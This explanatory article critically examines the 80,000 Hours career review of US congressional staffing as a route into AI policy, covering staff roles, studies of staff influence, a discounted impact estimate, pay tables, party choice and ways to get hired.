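# The 80,000 Hours career review of congressional staffing as a path into AI policy

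## What the review is and what congressional staffers do

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. It is named for the approximate number of hours in a working life and is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Much of its advice takes the form of career reviews, web pages that each assess how much good a person might do in one line of work, whom it suits and how to get in. One review recommends working as a staffer in the US Congress. Staffers are employees who research, draft and negotiate on behalf of the country's 535 elected legislators. 80,000 Hours now also recommends this path to people who want to shape government policy on artificial intelligence, though mostly on other, newer pages.

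Richard Batty wrote *Congressional staffing* for 80,000 Hours, which lists it under May 2018 in its archive of his work. The review rates the career "Recommended", meaning that for someone well suited to the job "it may be the best way for you to have a social impact". The listed advantages are the potential for large impact on pressing global problems, deep knowledge of government and a strong network in it, exciting work, and a chance to advance quickly towards important political and policy positions. The disadvantages are long hours under high pressure, an uncertain path that depends on political conditions, the need to work on policies one disagrees with, and pay that is generally lower than in the private sector or the executive branch (the president's offices and the federal agencies).

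The review recommends congressional staffing mainly as a starting point, especially for people without a master's degree in policy, security studies or international relations. 80,000 Hours thinks the executive branch has more high-impact jobs at its most senior levels, and it advises readers not to aim solely at becoming a congressional staffer.

By its own label the review rests on a "medium-depth investigation". In practice that meant conversations with four people. One was working as a staffer at the time, one had been an intern in Congress, and the other two held senior jobs in the federal government, which one of them had reached after a spell as a staffer. The reading covered several books and articles, and 80,000 Hours singles out four as the most helpful:

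- Sara Hagedorn's 2015 doctoral dissertation on staffers' part in making policy
- *Act of Congress*, Robert Kaiser's book on how the institution works, which follows the financial reform law of 2010
- *The Waxman Report*, by the former congressman Henry Waxman
- a study of staff networks in the House of Representatives

A few more studies, on lobbying and on why staffers quit, turn up along the way.

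This is thin evidence for a career recommendation, and 80,000 Hours more or less agrees. It warns that there is little evidence on what staffers contribute to legislation and that its conclusions could change. Hagedorn's dissertation is a particularly poor fit because she interviewed staff who work for a single member, while Batty thinks the best jobs are with committees and party leaders. The review notes this mismatch in a footnote, and adds that staffers, the only people she interviewed, might overestimate their own influence. The review's open questions include how much better the Senate is than the House and how anyone learns to make good policy.

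### A general review, partly updated

The review covers more than AI. Batty argues that government matters for biorisk (the danger from pandemics and biological weapons), AI safety and public policy, nuclear security, and research funding. One of the argument's four paragraphs is about AI. There, Batty notes that the government has no department dedicated to AI safety but has started some related work, and guesses that its involvement will grow.

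The page has been partly updated since 2018. It mentions the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, created in 2022, and has a photograph from February 2023 at the top. But its salary tables still show pay for 2013, and it still gives the federal budget as "about $4 trillion", while a guide that 80,000 Hours published in November 2025 puts it at roughly $6 trillion. The page therefore looks more current than it is, and readers can't tell which claims have been rechecked.

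### Where the AI advice is now

Three other pages give the advice on AI. The oldest is 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), revised in July 2023. It argues that a significant number of people should build the expertise to work on US policy towards the long-term effects and catastrophic risks of AI, and sets out the case for and against. It links to Batty's review as "a detailed career profile" and recommends working in Congress with the aim of joining the staff of a relevant committee. It lists this route fairly low, after jobs at leading AI companies, fellowships, postgraduate study and think tanks, although 80,000 Hours describes the order as highly uncertain. A note at the top now directs readers to the November 2025 guide.

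That guide, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, is for people who have already decided to work on AI policy and want to know where. It covers Congress, the White House, the federal agencies, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. The section on Congress is fairly blunt about the drawbacks. Bills rarely pass on their own, so most policy changes have to be part of a law that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill, and power has been shifting to the executive branch for decades. For practical detail, the guide refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The guide's list of further resources from 80,000 Hours does not include Batty's review.

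The newest page is 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 career review with the same rating and "medium-depth" label as the 2018 one. It covers the executive branch, Congress, the states and government contractors, and has a short passage on Congress that lists committees worth targeting. One of the main drawbacks it lists is a higher risk of doing accidental harm than in most other AI governance work. Batty discusses this risk too but doesn't include it in his list of cons. 80,000 Hours also warns that recommendations about particular agencies and roles "age quickly", and that readers shouldn't rely on any single source, including its own page. This warning applies even more to the 2018 review. Batty's review is still the organisation's longest account of the job itself, but the newer pages are better for choosing an office.

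### Who works in Congress

Congress has two chambers, the Senate with 100 members and the House of Representatives with 435. Each member runs a separate office with its own priorities and culture, so people sometimes describe Congress as 535 small businesses. Most congressional staffers work in these offices and are called personal staff. Many of them do not work on legislation. A Congressional Research Service sample of job advertisements placed by members' offices between about December 2014 and September 2019 covered 33 position titles, including caseworker, scheduler and press secretary. Batty's review covers only staffers who work on legislation.

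Congressional staffers have a recognisable career ladder. It starts with an internship, and interns spend much of their time answering the telephone. The next step is usually staff assistant, whom the University of Virginia's *Description of the Field* calls the office's main point of contact. A legislative correspondent drafts the member's replies to letters from constituents (the voters the member represents). A legislative assistant handles a set of policy issues and briefs the member on them, and a legislative director runs the whole legislative team. The Senate Employment Office's *position descriptions* list the experience Senate offices prefer at each level and mention similar jobs on committees. The matches in the last column are approximate because every office sets its own titles.

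| Job in a senator's office | Preferred experience | Main work | Nearest committee job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 0–2 years | Answers phones, greets visitors, arranges tours, sorts mail | Staff assistant |
| Legislative correspondent | 0–2 years or more | Drafts replies to constituents, does research for senior staff | Research assistant |
| Legislative aide | 2–4 years or more | Answers mail and handles a small set of policy issues | Research assistant |
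| Legislative assistant | 3–5 years or more | Drafts bills and amendments, recommends votes, prepares the senator for hearings | Professional staff member or counsel |
| Legislative director | Substantial experience in Congress or the administration | Sets legislative priorities, manages the legislative staff | Staff director |

These timings are slower than those in the November 2025 80,000 Hours guide, which says that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. A Senate office would like its legislative assistants to have at least three to five years of policy experience. The two may be compatible if the people who advance quickly work in the House. The Senate Employment Office lists a legislative aide or assistant job in the House as a possible next step for a Senate legislative correspondent, which suggests that people reach the same title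 earlier there.

Committee staff work for a congressional committee, a group of members that deals with an area of policy. Bills normally go through a committee, which can amend, advance or shelve them, so its staff work mainly on the substance of legislation and spend very little time on constituents. A professional staff member on a Senate committee drafts bills, investigates the agencies the committee oversees, finds witnesses for hearings and writes questions for senators to ask them. For this role, Senate committees prefer three to five years of policy experience, plus earlier work in Congress or a relevant agency. For a staff director, they prefer eight to ten years of policy and management experience. The usual advice, given in both the 2018 and 2026 reviews, is therefore to start on a member's personal staff and move to a committee later.

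Which committee to aim for depends on the issue, and Batty's list is dated. It covers all of 80,000 Hours' priority problems and omits the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both chambers' Judiciary committees. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours includes House Energy and Commerce on its AI list because it covers commercial AI regulation, and Senate Judiciary because it takes up AI harms and safety. 80,000 Hours also lists a House Judiciary subcommittee, but warns that it deals mostly with copyright and patents, despite its name. The newer list omits the Foreign Affairs and Homeland Security committees, which Batty recommends.

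Nearly every policy job on a committee belongs to a party. The majority, the party with more seats in the chamber, supplies the chair of each committee. The ranking member, the senior member from the other party, leads the minority side. The chair and ranking member each direct their own policy and communications staff. Most of the Senate's administrative committee staff, such as the clerk who looks after the budget and the hearing room, serve both sides, and the Senate calls them "non-designated". The majority decides which bills come up for a vote, so its staff have a better chance of getting something passed, but an election can change which party is in the majority. The 80,000 Hours guide gives a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, the Senate matters more than the House, committees more than personal offices, and the majority more than the minority. It adds in a footnote that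 one influential member can matter more than an entire committee.

Leadership staff work for the politicians who run each chamber, such as the Speaker of the House. Batty names leadership jobs alongside committee jobs as the best positions for having an impact. Later on the same page, though, 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know much about what leadership staff do or how influential they are, and calls it only "plausible" that they could be powerful. The claim about leadership jobs is therefore close to a guess, unlike the claim about committee jobs, which has some evidence behind it.

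### Permission and money

The difference between authorizing and appropriations committees also matters for anyone choosing a committee. Authorizing committees oversee agencies and programmes and write the laws that set what they may do. The appropriations committee in each chamber decides how much money they receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) describes this as a division of labour between committees that produces two separate laws.

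*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) defines an authorization as any provision in a statute that sets out the government's authority to act. It can create an agency or a programme and set policy for it, but provides no funding by itself. Saturno defines an appropriation as a provision that lets an agency commit money and pay it out of the Treasury for stated purposes, usually within a stated period. The Constitution requires only that spending follow an appropriation made by law. The requirement that an authorization come first is from the House and Senate's own rules. The House rule dates from 1837, when arguments over policy had been holding up spending bills, and the Senate rule dates from 1850.

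Suppose Congress passes a law that permits the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, to spend $500 million on AI safety research. In the House, the Science Committee would have considerable influence over the text because it has jurisdiction over the agency. To get the money, the foundation also needs an appropriations act, and Congress writes new ones each year. The appropriators may provide the full $500 million, a tenth of it, or nothing, and may change their minds the next year. Providing more than $500 million is harder because House rules treat any amount above the authorized ceiling as unauthorized, which opens it to a procedural objection. But Congress makes these rules for itself and, as Saturno explains, can choose to fund a programme that has no current authorization.

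80,000 Hours blurs the distinction between authorizing programs and funding them in one passage, where it writes that committees draft budget legislation for the agencies they oversee. If "budget" means money, that is true only of the appropriations committees. Elsewhere the review keeps the two apart, and its estimate of how much good a staffer can do relies on stories about appropriations staff. In the $500 million example, a Science Committee staffer could influence what counts as safety research, who may apply for funding and what the foundation has to report back, while an appropriations staffer could influence whether there is any money that year.

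## How much difference a staffer can make

Batty's case for the job rests on four claims: the government matters for the world's most pressing problems, Congress steers the government, staff shape what Congress does, and a person focused on impact can do more good in the job than the typical staffer. His advice follows only if all four are true, and he supports some better than others.

The claims about the power of government and Congress are the easiest to support. The government can regulate companies, negotiate with other states, gather intelligence and spend more than any other organisation. Congress sets agencies' rules and budgets, sometimes down to single programmes. One of Batty's examples is a 2013 law on pandemic preparedness, which renewed a fund for developing and buying medical countermeasures and let the Food and Drug Administration approve products faster in an emergency.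 He also warns against thinking of impact as passing a single bill. Tobacco regulation and food labelling took years, sometimes decades, of hearings, press work and bargaining.

Most of Batty's evidence is about the influence of staff. He devotes three short paragraphs to the claim that a well-meaning person can do better than the typical staffer, and offers no evidence for it. He suggests that such a person might give more evidence-based advice, bring specialist knowledge, or pay more attention to the long-term future. That may well be right, but the whole recommendation depends on it, because a powerful job is only worth taking for its impact if you would use the power better than the person who would otherwise have it.

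### Julie Chon and the derivatives rules

The review's best example of a staffer's influence is Julie Chon, whose story Batty takes from Robert Kaiser's *Act of Congress*. Chon, who had spent six years in finance before moving into politics, was on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee when its chairman, Chris Dodd, was writing new financial rules after the 2008 crash. In October 2009 she flew to Turkey for a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and happened to sit next to Pierre Cardon of the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the body that coordinates bank regulation among rich countries. They talked for nearly eight hours about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Cardon showed her a report on why derivatives could be so risky and told her whom to see at the meeting.

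Aides to the committee's senior Republican had been complaining about a shortage of good research. Chon went looking for people who could persuade them. She brought in Steve Eisman, a hedge fund manager who had made hundreds of millions of dollars betting against the housing market, to talk to staff from both parties. She also found Nigel Bolton of the investment firm BlackRock, who was helping to wind down the failed insurer AIG's derivatives, to brief both senators and staff. Dodd's team wrote its first draft the same month. It would have let regulators force most derivatives trades onto exchanges and make the parties to private trades post collateral. Derivatives rules became an important part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

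Much of this rests on Chon's own recollections, and others were already pushing in the same direction. She came back from Turkey having noticed an international consensus forming around strict new rules, and her boss was already sponsoring a reform bill. Nobody can say how much weaker the derivatives section would have been without her. The story is better evidence of how a staffer's influence works than of how much she changed the bill. Chon found information the committee lacked and chose who would present it, in the month when the chairman's team was drafting.

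The evidence that a staffer made a difference looks a bit stronger for Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Congressman Henry Waxman. In 1981, he heard from contacts at the Centers for Disease Control about a strange pneumonia among gay men in Los Angeles. In April 1982, when there were about 200 known cases, he put together the first congressional hearing on what became known as AIDS. Because it was the first, it is easier to believe that the disease got attention sooner because of him. Still, both stories come from books about legislative successes, which don't feature staffers who tried the same things and failed.

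### Studies of staff influence

For her dissertation, *Taking the Lead*, Hagedorn (2015) surveyed 530 current and former staffers and studied five House and Senate offices. She found that staff come up with policy ideas and often set the agenda, especially if they are experienced, well connected and close to their boss. Batty acknowledges that the dissertation focuses on personal staff, relies on what staffers say about themselves, and counts influence of any size on any policy, including small changes to trivial bills. He doesn't mention that Hagedorn had worked in the Senate for seven years. In her acknowledgements, she writes that many of the respondents were friends and colleagues, and that friends and former colleagues ran many of the five offices. These connections probably got her franker answers, but they make the sample less representative.

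Batty also quotes the dissertation for the claim that staffers "exert considerable independent influence". The quoted passage appears word for word in Montgomery and Nyhan's *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2017), where it summarises older scholarship. It is not a finding of either study. Batty lists that paper among his four most helpful sources but reports none of its results.

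Those results are modest. Montgomery and Nyhan linked any two House members who had employed the same senior aide in the current two-year Congress or the previous two, and asked whether linked members were more alike than their seniority, party status and committee posts would predict. They compared members' legislative effectiveness scores, which average about 1 and reflect how far a member's bills get and how important those bills are. If a member's linked colleagues score one point higher, the model predicts that the member scores 0.043 higher (95% credible interval 0.0095 to 0.096). When they added mid-level policy staff, they could no longer distinguish this effect from zero. For voting records, they found a small effect only when they included policy staff.

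Montgomery and Nyhan checked whether the result could arise because members hire people from offices like their own. Links through junior staff, who shouldn't affect lawmaking, showed no effect. Links that had not formed yet, which also shouldn't matter, gave an estimate of 0.027, with a margin of error wide enough to include the main result. Montgomery and Nyhan therefore advise some caution about reading the result as entirely causal.

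Staff experience seems to matter mainly for committee chairs and newly elected members. In *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) compared the total years each House member's legislative staff had spent in Congress with the same effectiveness score, for 1997 to 2013. They found no reliable benefit for the average member. For committee chairs, about seven and a half more years of combined staff experience was associated with a score one point higher, roughly the output of one extra lawmaker. For newly elected members, every five years was associated with a score about 11% higher, although the margin of error ran from just above zero to 21%. Larger staffs brought no general benefit.

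The newest and most ambitious study, Kao and Ji's *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (2025), used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 personal staffers who changed offices. If office A introduces fewer bills and office B more after someone moves from A to B, that person was probably productive. Kao and Ji apply this reasoning to all the moves at once to separate the staff's contribution from the member's. Depending on the method, staff account for between 37% and 49% of the gap in bills introduced between high-output and low-output offices. Another method gave 85.5%, but that estimate is so imprecise that they treat it only as a sanity check. In their main comparison, the share drops to between 20% and 25% for bills that get out of committee or pass the House, stages where committee staff and party leaders take over, and is about 40% for bills that become law.

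The 40% figure describes a difference between offices, produced by whole teams of up to 18 people. Kao and Ji estimate that the median staffer adds almost no bills, partly because most staffers don't work on legislation, while a handful add about as much as a member of Congress. A staffer's effect starts in the quarter they arrive and disappears in the quarter they leave. Kao and Ji also find that a good staffer adds more in the office of an effective member. This fits the finding on committee chairs and suggests that a staffer's choice of boss greatly affects what they can do.

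All three House studies leave out committee staff. Kao and Ji cite 2023 research by Ommundsen that found committees with experienced staff produce more legislation, so the pattern may well hold there too. More seriously, effectiveness scores and bill counts measure success at writing and passing bills, regardless of their quality. The studies make it much more believable that staff matter, but they give no evidence that an altruistic staffer would do better than a typical one.

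### What lobbyists' earnings can tell us

Batty also gives indirect evidence. Many lobbyists used to work in government, often as congressional staff. He reasons that if they still have influence through the relationships they formed there, people still in Congress should have at least as much.

He relies on two studies. One is *Money, Priorities, and Stalemate* (2014), in which Frank Baumgartner and colleagues grouped the people fighting over each policy into sides that wanted the same outcome. 80,000 Hours reports that the side with more former officials lobbying for it won 63% of the time, while the side with more high-level allies in government won 78% of the time. A related paper, *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015), describes the team's sample as 98 randomly chosen policy issues from between 1998 and 2002. By comparison, the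 side with more lobbyists and bigger budgets won only half the time, according to UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. But the 63% figure is a correlation, and former officials may prefer to work for the side that is going to win. "Former officials" is also a broader group than former staffers.

The other study, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, followed lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year at the median. The drop was sudden and lasting. Lobbyists linked to senators on the Finance and Appropriations committees, or to representatives on Ways and Means, lost a lot. Those whose old bosses sat on none of these committees had no statistically detectable loss.

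This is good evidence that clients pay for access to powerful politicians. It is much weaker evidence that staffers have influence of their own, and may even count against that idea. The lobbyists kept their expertise and their knowledge of Congress, but still lost a quarter of their revenue because the politician they were connected to left office. Kao and Ji cite this study for the rival view that staffers are "pawns" whose value lies chiefly in their connection to a member. But the lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue, so clients were presumably paying for other things as well.

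The two jobs also differ in that a lobbyist pushes for whatever the client wants, while a staffer who pushes for something the boss doesn't want may soon be fired. And fees reflect what clients hope to get, which may be more than they do get. So the inference from lobbyists to staffers works for access, since a current aide sees far more of a senator than a former one does, but it doesn't show how often that access changes the senator's mind.

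### The $100 million estimate

Batty's boldest claim is that a staffer on the right committee may be able to do as much good as moving tens of millions of dollars to the best programmes in a field. His estimate draws on conversations with government employees, in which 80,000 Hours heard of several occasions when a single staffer on an appropriations committee had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million or more. One senior official thought that an extra $100 million for excellent government programmes was worth about as much as moving $50 million to similarly promising programmes outside government. Batty compares this with foundation programme officers, who can influence up to $10–20 million a year, and with quantitative traders, who in the best cases make around $10 million a year.

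The $50 million is for one episode, while the other figures are annual. If a foundation officer influences $15 million a year, the staffer does better only if such an episode happens more than about once every three years and four months. Compared with the trader, the threshold is once every five years, or less often in practice, because the $10 million is pay before tax and living costs. Batty doesn't say how often one staffer gets such a chance. The average House personal staffer in Kao and Ji's data stays in Congress for just over two years.

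He also leaves out two discounts. Without that staffer, a colleague or the committee's chair might have found some of the money anyway, so only part of the $100 million is counterfactual impact. And someone choosing a career today has no guarantee of ever reaching an appropriations committee. Here is an illustration with made-up percentages. Suppose that a fifth of the change was really down to the staffer, and that a person starting out has a one in five chance of getting such a post:

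$50 million × 20% × 20% = $2 million

The estimate is $12.5 million if both percentages are 50%, but $250,000 if they are 10% and 5%. Nobody has measured either percentage, so the estimate could be off by a factor of 50. If the extra money came from another good programme's budget, the estimate should also subtract the loss to that programme.

The same discounts apply to the alternatives. Someone else would have given out much of the foundation officer's money, and very few people become top traders. The discounts probably differ between careers, so the ranking doesn't depend only on how often the big episodes happen. The next trader in line probably wouldn't have given the money away, so almost all of a trader's donations may be money that charities would not otherwise have received, while a staffer shares each decision with many other people. The $100 million story shows that some staffers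 occasionally have a very large effect, but it isn't enough to rank staffing against other careers.

### Rules, budgets and AI

The estimate is even harder to apply to AI, because many of the important policies are rules. In its November 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours lists liability for companies whose systems cause serious harm, safety evaluations before powerful systems are deployed, and export controls on advanced chips, alongside research funding. There is no agreed way to put a dollar value on a liability clause. Money still matters a great deal for small programmes. By the guide's figures, federal departments spent about $69 million on national AI research institutes in 2024, so a single $100 million episode would exceed that year's spending on the whole programme, but it would be less than 1% of the $11 billion spent on autonomous military applications.

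Staffers shape rules mostly through the details, which can decide whether a law works. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours gives the example of opioids. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that had some good provisions but dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving up deaths, which kept rising through 2022. AI policy also has to deal with a problem that keeps changing.

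Congress's dependence on must-pass bills and its loss of power to the executive branch also limit what a staffer can do. When a proposal has to be attached to a must-pass bill, more people can weaken or drop it. Some offices also write bills just for show, which is another reason to be careful with studies that count bills.

80,000 Hours has decent replies to this. Executive orders can't override laws, and only Congress can do things like create an agency or raise taxes. Cooperation between the parties also gets less press than fighting, so Congress looks less effective than it is. And it can move quickly when a policy window opens, as it did when it passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of a staffer's impact may come in a few weeks like those. Chon had such a window during the financial crisis, but other staffers may leave before one opens.

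One of the main AI questions for Congress is whether federal law should replace state law. In June 2025, Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. California passed a law that September requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and New York enacted its own transparency rules in January 2026. In December 2025, an executive order revived the idea of limiting state laws, using lawsuits, conditions on federal funding and plans for a federal framework that would override state rules. In its 2026 review, written before that year's midterm elections, 80,000 Hours still treats such an override as a risk to state-level work and describes the Senate Commerce Committee as particularly active on AI bills. A binding national framework would need an act of Congress, and staff draft the kind of text that could settle, in a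 few lines, which state rules survive.

80,000 Hours argues that even people in fairly junior government roles can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to experts. But its 2026 review doesn't name an AI provision that a congressional staffer wrote, changed or stopped, so it has no AI equivalent of the Chon story. For now, the case that staffers can make a big difference in AI policy rests on analogy with finance, public health and budgets.

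### The risk of doing harm

The staffers in the $100 million stories both raised and cut budgets. Batty calls influence "a double-edged sword" and finds the danger especially disturbing for problems like pandemics and nuclear crises, because it is hard to know which policies help. He still thinks the work is often worth doing.

In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours rates the risk of doing harm as higher in congressional staffing than in most other AI governance careers. One reason is that government is slow to undo its mistakes. A think tank can correct a bad report much more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law. Another is that most colleagues in government won't be prioritising AI safety, which makes it harder for a staffer to stay focused on it. A staffer might tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for the other side to dismiss. They might also help pass legislation that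 falsely reassures people that the risks are under control, or hold back technology that would have done a lot of good.

This could change the estimate more than either discount. If the staffer backs the right change 60% of the time and an equally harmful one the other 40%, the expected benefit falls from the illustrative $2 million to $400,000. At 50% it is zero, however influential the staffer is. So the claim that a person focused on impact will do better than the typical staffer matters more than any of the findings about how much power staff have, though it is the claim Batty supports least.

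80,000 Hours advises people to avoid actions that might do a lot of harm, to build expertise and learn from others in the field, and to take on projects that match their abilities. This is sensible but takes time. In its 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours also tells readers who expect the crucial AI decisions within three to five years to move into AI-focused work sooner. The guide suggests congressional jobs partly because people can advance quickly in them. Someone who follows that advice may gain influence over AI law before they know enough to use it well.

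## Judging fit and getting a job in Congress

Batty puts networking and building alliances first among the traits the job needs, because congressional staffers spend much of their time getting other people to agree to things. Power is more spread out in Congress than in a federal agency, so getting anything done means assembling a coalition of people with different incentives. A staffer has to earn trust quickly, stay in touch, and understand what people mean but don't say. People can improve these skills on the job, but Batty thinks anyone who dislikes the idea of working on them should probably do something else.

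He also says staffers need patience with slow processes, enough impatience to keep pushing, and some tolerance for job insecurity. Staffers lose their jobs if their boss loses an election, and House members are up for election every two years. The 2026 80,000 Hours review also warns that networking and status matter a lot in Washington's culture, and that having the right ideas isn't always enough to get ahead.

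The hours are long. Batty wrote that some staffers work 40-hour weeks, while many others often work 12-hour days. Estimates of 50 to 60 hours a week are common for when Congress is in session, and 80,000 Hours says in its November 2025 guide that 60 or more is common. Staffers may spend much of that time on subjects other than AI, since a legislative assistant in a small House office can have five or six policy areas to cover. They will also spend some of it on policies they think are bad. Batty suggests choosing a boss and a party you roughly agree with, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

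Most staffers seem to like the job. In a 2013 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, which 80,000 Hours cites, 80% were satisfied with their job overall, and half of those were very satisfied. But the survey missed people who hated the work and had already left. One effective altruist who quit a staff job described staffers as idealistic, hard-working and professional at their best, and as uptight, cutthroat and narcissistic at their worst. This person learned a lot and left for a great job, but wished someone had warned them about the culture. Neither this account nor the survey shows how common that experience is.

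The easiest way to test fit is to talk to former staffers, who usually have more time than current ones. An internship gives a good sense of the culture but is a poor test of the work, because someone who dislikes answering phones might still enjoy drafting bills. A congressional fellowship tests fit with the legislative job, although most programmes are meant for people with a graduate degree or several years of experience.

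### What the jobs pay

Pay has risen a lot since 2013, the year Batty used for the averages in the review's tables. The table below compares those averages with 2025 averages from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) and the agency's matching report on senators' offices, which uses the fiscal year. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

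| Job | House, 2013 | House, 2025 | Senate, 2013 | Senate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent | $38,589 | $64,525 | $39,396 | $66,550 |
| Legislative assistant | $48,395 | $78,712 | $65,043 | $90,908 |
| Legislative director | $79,804 | $123,112 | $128,555 | $174,008 |
| Chief of staff | $143,800 | $188,872 | $161,550 | $213,084 |

Prices rose by about 38% over the same period, so pay for House legislative assistants rose roughly 18% in real terms, while pay for those in the Senate barely kept up with inflation.

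The review's tables leave out staff assistants' pay, which is relevant to new graduates. The median in 2025 was $60,007 in House offices and $56,629 in Senate offices. The House has a minimum salary of $45,000. The Senate's legal minimum is only $3,757 a year, and the lowest-paid staff assistant in the Congressional Research Service's sample made $34,807, possibly for part-time work. Batty describes junior staffers waiting tables or tutoring to cover their living costs. That may be less common now, because the median House staff assistant earns about a third more than in 2016 after inflation. The samples cover only people who kept the same title in the same office all year, so they exclude recent hires.

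Committee jobs pay much better. In 2026 dollars, the median professional staff member on a House committee made $129,509 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, about 60% more than a legislative assistant in a House member's office. The Senate median for the same committee job was $125,499, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Staff Pay, Selected Positions, FY2001-FY2025* (2026). Staff directors made around $230,000 in both chambers.

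### Party and citizenship

People must choose a party before they apply for even an internship. 80,000 Hours notes in its 2025 guide that staffers almost always stay with the party they start in. Jobs come through contacts, and an intern in a Republican office mostly meets Republicans, who can recommend them to other Republicans. Smaller things also count, such as registering with a party or joining a partisan student group. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation can tie someone to one party for many roles, and may shut them out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House.

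It is better to pick the party you agree with more, rather than the one in the majority, because you will have to argue for its positions every day. Control of a chamber can also change every two years, while the choice of party can last a whole career. Offices prefer to hire people from their own state or district, but someone whose local members all belong to the other party is usually better off applying elsewhere. Anyone who isn't ready to choose can start at a nonpartisan think tank.

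The sources disagree about how many congressional jobs are open to green-card holders (permanent residents who aren't citizens). In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours says that jobs in Congress usually require citizenship. In its 2026 review, it says some staff jobs are open to green-card holders but are even harder for them to get. Others who know Congress well say most staff jobs are open to them, because Congress writes its own employment rules. These claims could all be roughly true if many offices are allowed to hire green-card holders but few do.

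Security clearances are a firmer barrier, since only citizens can get them. Most congressional jobs don't need a clearance. Many that do are on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, and some are on Appropriations, all of which matter for AI. A green-card holder would do better to aim for a committee such as Senate Commerce or House Science.

### Getting in

New graduates usually start with an internship and then move to an entry-level job, and a degree in any subject will do. Interns rarely go straight into a job in the same office, because there are far more interns than vacancies, but more than half of full-time staff were once interns. Batty describes internships as usually unpaid. Congress has since given members' offices money to pay interns, so a paid internship is a realistic aim, though some offices still don't pay.

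Many offices never advertise their vacancies and ask trusted colleagues for names instead, so applicants need someone to mention them to the person hiring. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 conversations over coffee aren't unusual for someone breaking into a new part of Washington. It also suggests writing online about AI policy to become known, whereas Batty told applicants to keep a low profile and avoid publishing controversial opinions. Applicants can do both by writing about the substance of policy and staying out of partisan fights.

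The first job doesn't have to involve AI. Staff turnover is high, so someone hired to cover tax can take over the AI portfolio when the colleague covering it leaves. Early on, having a boss who supports your career may matter more than working on AI.

People can also come in from outside with expertise. Julie Chon, the Banking Committee staffer who worked on derivatives, left banking in 2004. Her knowledge of finance made her useful to the committee, but she needed contacts to get in, and she had none in Washington. She volunteered for John Kerry's presidential campaign and befriended two of his speechwriters, who helped her find a job at the Democrats' campaign committee for Senate races. Seven months later she moved to the Democratic Policy Committee, where she got to know Shawn Maher. After the Democrats won the Senate in 2006, Maher became staff director of the Banking Committee, and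 Chon joined its staff.

Fellowships let technical people skip the junior jobs. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs one of the best known, for people with a science doctorate, or an engineering master's plus work experience. Its stipend is $75,000 to $100,000 for the year, according to 80,000 Hours. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Fellowship does the same for people who work on emerging technology. Outside organisations usually pay the fellows, so offices get them free and tend to want them. Winning a fellowship is harder than finding an office afterwards, and TechCongress fellows have averaged more than seven offers each.

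80,000 Hours has largely changed its advice on doctorates. In 2018, Batty called a science or technology PhD a good choice for AI and biorisk, partly because few people with strong technical backgrounds seek jobs in Congress. By November 2025, 80,000 Hours generally thought PhDs weren't worth the time for people interested in policy, since they can take more than six years and have limited benefit outside academia and some technical niches. It makes exceptions for people who have already started one, for shorter British doctorates, and for certain research-heavy or executive-branch jobs. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* also warned about long prerequisites and said technical expertise matters more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. The 2026 review still lists relevant PhDs as useful, which is compatible with this advice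 because a doctorate can be useful to someone who already has one without being worth starting.

Batty thought a place on a top policy master's course was probably a better choice than most entry-level jobs in Congress. 80,000 Hours now suggests shorter or part-time courses for people who expect the main decisions about AI to come soon.

One of the 2018 recommendations probably no longer applies. Batty advised people finishing advanced degrees to choose the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a fast track into federal agencies, over most congressional jobs. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the government's personnel office to end the programme. The 2026 review from 80,000 Hours still mentions it, so readers may want to check with the personnel office before planning around it.

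### How long it takes

Suppose a new graduate starts an internship in early 2027 and becomes a staff assistant that summer. Promotion to legislative assistant typically takes another two to three years in the House and three to five in the Senate, so the graduate would reach that position in 2029 or 2030 in the House, or between 2030 and 2032 in the Senate. Senate committees prefer professional staff with three to five years of policy experience. If only the years as a legislative assistant count, a graduate who took the House route could move to a Senate committee between about 2032 and 2035.

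A mid-career engineer who wins a fellowship starting in autumn 2027 would spend the first few months mostly shadowing experienced staff and helping with research. By the middle of 2028, the engineer could be doing much the same work as a legislative assistant. Some offices train their fellows badly, though, and fellows rarely change much policy in their first year. The main benefit of the fellowship is a better chance of a permanent job.

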